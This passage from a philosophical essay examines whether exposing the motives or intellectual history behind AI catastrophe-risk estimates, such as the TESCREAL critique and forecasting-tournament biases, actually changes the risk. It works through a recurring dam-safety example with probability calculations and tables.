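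Their point about anchoring seems stronger. Because nobody can wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Now that its medians are public, forecasters in a later tournament could score well by staying close to them. Estimates might then converge without any new evidence, which would make the later agreement weaker evidence but would not affect the original estimates.

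### Motives for playing down a risk

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside because, in their view, the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. That rule is no use for estimating a probability, because anyone who looks only for reasons to lower an estimate will end up with a lower one, whatever the evidence supports.

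The same treatment applies to people with commercial reasons to dismiss a risk. Debunking their reassurances makes the danger more probable on the evidence, the opposite of what debunking a warning does. Suppose the dam's owner tells the villagers that it is sound, and they think he is three times as likely to say so if it is sound as if it is faulty. The probability of a fault falls from 5% to about 1.7%. If they then find out that he would have said so either way, because he is trying to sell the dam, the probability returns to 5%.

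An AI company might want customers and governments to believe that its products are safe, but it might also gain from talk of their terrifying power, which makes them sound impressive to investors. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, mocks chief executives who promise that AI will bring utopia any day now, at a price of seven trillion dollars. Since money can push people's statements in either direction, we need to know not only that a speaker has an interest but also what he would have said if the facts had been different.

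### The genealogy that Gebru and Torres gave

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a history of the ideas behind attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imagined system more intelligent than anything we have seen. They argued that the values behind this goal come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They said the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They used the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies, including transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance people, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

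Gebru and Torres were mainly attacking the wish to build AGI. The history they give has no direct bearing on how probable an AI catastrophe is, but someone could try to extend it to that question. Eugenicists ranked people by intelligence. A person who has absorbed that habit of thought might find it obvious, whether or not it is true, that a more intelligent machine would dominate humanity. If they have no other reason for this assumption, they should give it up until they find one. Other people may have reached the same view by studying how AI systems behave, and the history wouldn't affect their reasons.

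R. A. Fisher, who did much to popularise significance tests, was a committed eugenicist. Researchers still use those tests to find out whether chemicals cause cancer, and Fisher's politics are no reason to ignore a positive result. Someone could reasonably ask whether his politics affected his choice of subjects or his interpretation of data about people, but answering that requires looking at the particular work.

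High estimates of risk are also hard to explain by this history alone. Effective accelerationists want AI development to go faster and mostly dismiss fears of extinction. Torres, whom DAIR quotes, contrasts them with effective altruists but says the two groups' visions of the future are "more or less identical". If one tradition has produced both people who expect a catastrophe and people who dismiss it, belonging to that tradition can't by itself explain why some members are so worried.

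In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes the seven ideologies as loosely connected and asks whether the label tells us anything. The looser the connections, the less we can infer about one belief from the history of another. Someone may have come to worry about AI through computer security without ever hearing of cosmism, one of the seven.

Gebru and Torres also made an argument that does not depend on the history of eugenics. According to their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific purpose by standard methods, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. An engineer can test a bridge under the heaviest traffic it is meant to carry, but it is much harder to say what would count as a full test of a machine meant to do everything.

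If nobody can test a system for safety, that is also a reason to take the danger seriously, because there can be no successful tests to show that the system is safe. This falls well short of making a catastrophe probable, but it shows that people who debunk one argument for a risk may be offering another. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) likewise criticise talk of AGI and "longtermist abstractions" while saying that they take long-term risks from powerful AI seriously.

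### What a belief does, as well as whether it is true

Srinivasan thinks many histories of ideas have a purpose other than debunking. Nietzsche and Foucault, as she reads them, cared less about whether a belief was true than about its effects, such as whose power it helped maintain. Her examples include the historian Samuel Moyn, who argued that talk of human rights had helped legitimise Western intervention. Moyn could be right even if people do have human rights.

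Gebru and Torres's complaint that people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability is partly of this kind. An official who wants the villagers' land might use the engineer's warning to move them out. If the dam really is cracked, the warning is true even though he is exploiting it. Proving that he has bad motives would then address the exploitation but not the danger from the dam.

### When both sides have a history

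Srinivasan doubts that debunking arguments can show that people lack knowledge, and she counts White among those who agree. A debunker might tell her that she is a feminist only because of a left-wing education. She would answer that her views come from reflecting on women's experiences, and that patriarchal beliefs come from a worse method. The debunker would reply that she calls her method better only because she already accepts feminism. She thinks there is no neutral way to describe the two methods, so the debunker too can prove her method unreliable only by assuming that she is wrong.

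Similarly, a sceptic about AI risk might tell a worried researcher that she would not believe in the danger if she had worked somewhere else. She might answer that she believes in it because of the arguments, and he might reply that they seem good to her only because of the people she works with. The villagers at the dam were better off because everyone could agree on how to check the water. Debunking is most tempting where no such check exists, but that is also where it is hardest to show that one side's way of forming beliefs is faulty.

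The sceptic's doubts also have a history. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a follow-up to the tournament, which found that many of the disagreements came from fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI. If a belief is unjustified whenever a different upbringing would have led someone to reject it, low estimates of risk are no better justified than high ones. Srinivasan argues that debunkers may also defeat themselves, since the principles of knowledge they rely on are products of a particular education too. She notes that someone who recently trained in philosophy at Oxford is much more likely to accept one of them.

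She allows that debunking can have force. To keep a belief after learning where it came from, we have to think of ourselves as lucky in our origins. Sometimes we plainly are, as when we compare ourselves with William Paley, who died before Darwin was born. Paley believed that nature showed signs of design, and we know better because we were born later. We can also expect that he would have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. The tournament's participants had no such reason for confidence, since sharing their evidence had changed few minds. Either side may be the lucky one, but neither can show this without relying on the views in dispute.

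### What changes on each account of risk

Whether exposing a motive changes a risk depends on what a risk is. The table shows what the main accounts of risk imply when the villagers discover that the engineer would have warned them anyway, assuming that nobody acts differently as a result.

| Account | What the discovery changes | The dam |
|---|---|---|
| Objective chance | Nothing | The chance of a collapse is still 10% or almost 0 |
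| Credence | The risk, for anyone who revises her beliefs | A villager who can't stop worrying stays at 1.4%, while her neighbour returns to 0.5% |
| Evidential probability | The risk relative to what the villagers now know | It falls from 1.4% to 0.5%, even for the villager who can't stop worrying |
| Nearness of harm | Nothing | If the dam is one heavy storm away from collapse, it still is |
| A causal threat to something people value | Nothing, as long as they still value it | A cracked dam still threatens their lives |
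| A link that people make between a danger and something they value | The risk, if they stop making the link | No risk remains once everyone has stopped thinking of the dam as a threat, even if it is cracked |

Keynes would add to the third row that, relative to the villagers' earlier evidence, the probability of a collapse is still 1.4%.

Debunking a belief also requires that there be something the believer has failed to track. Kahane points out that evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics presuppose objectivism, the view that there are moral facts independent of our attitudes. Similarly, calling a biased forecaster's 10% inflated presupposes that a lower figure would have been correct, either because it is the chance or because the evidence supports it. Someone who believes only in credences can say only that her own figure is lower and that she distrusts how the forecaster reached his.

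### Debunking the value of a vast future

A risk includes both an event's probability and a judgment about what makes the event bad, so people can debunk the judgment without changing the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people consider extinction almost unimaginably bad because it would prevent the existence of everyone who might ever be born, including people living in computer simulations. On that view, even a tiny probability of extinction outweighs nearly everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal happiness is worth more than anything we could lose.

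Suppose there is a 1% probability of extinction, which would kill 8 billion people and prevent 8 trillion future lives, and a 5% probability of a war that would kill 4 billion people. Humanity would recover from the war and still have 8 trillion descendants.

| Danger | Expected loss, counting future lives | Expected loss, counting only people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | About 80 billion lives | 80 million lives |
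| War | 200 million lives | 200 million lives |

If we become convinced that we value future lives only because of a discredited ideology, and we stop counting them, the expected harm of extinction falls by a factor of about 1,000. The war then becomes the greater risk, although neither probability has changed. But extinction still carries 80 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that, with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk of catastrophe would justify drastic policies if we could trust the figure. Debunking longtermism therefore doesn't answer someone who is worried about people alive today.

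The result is different for existential catastrophes that kill nobody. If humanity settled permanently into a comfortable but stagnant way of life, most of the loss would be what future people might have achieved. Someone who stops valuing that potential may see little harm left, and could reasonably say that such stagnation is no longer much of a risk.

It is hard to debunk some values without debunking others. Kahane argues that one cannot consistently use evolution to discredit particular moral judgements while accepting the broader argument that it discredits all evaluative beliefs. Evolution can easily explain why we fear death, so a debunker who relies on it might have to dismiss the badness of dying in a flood along with the value of the far future. She might even end up giving the far future more weight, because it is easier to find an evolutionary explanation for loving our own children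 than for caring about strangers a million years from now.

People can also criticise a value without discussing its origins. A commenter on the forum thread *Conspiracy theories left futurism and the attack on TESCREAL* thought that Torres and Gebru sometimes said false or misleading things about effective altruists, but considered it more worthwhile to work on the problems in the moral theories themselves. If a theory about future people would justify atrocities in imagined cases, or impose risks on the living that the public would never accept, that counts against the theory however respectable its history is. Such criticism gives a reason to think the value is mistaken, whereas a debunking argument can only remove a reason for accepting it.

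### When a changed belief changes the danger

In the table of accounts, nobody acted on the discovery. Suppose instead that after the engineer's warning, the villagers have the owner keep the reservoir half empty. This reduces a faulty dam's chance of collapsing this year from 10% to 2%. With a 13.6% probability of a fault, the probability of a collapse is about 0.27%. When the villagers learn that she warns everybody, they let the reservoir fill up again. The probability of a fault goes back to 5%, but the probability of a collapse rises to 0.5%.

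The villagers are now less confident that the dam is faulty but, by their own reckoning, in more danger. If there is a fault, the objective chance has also risen, from 2% to 10%. This case differs from the puzzle about whether a soothing advertisement makes a reactor safer, because the dam now holds back more water. The villagers may still have been right to refill the reservoir if they needed the water badly enough. But discovering the engineer's motive did not settle that, because at 5% a fault was still possible, and keeping the reservoir half full might have been a reasonable precaution even before she arrived.
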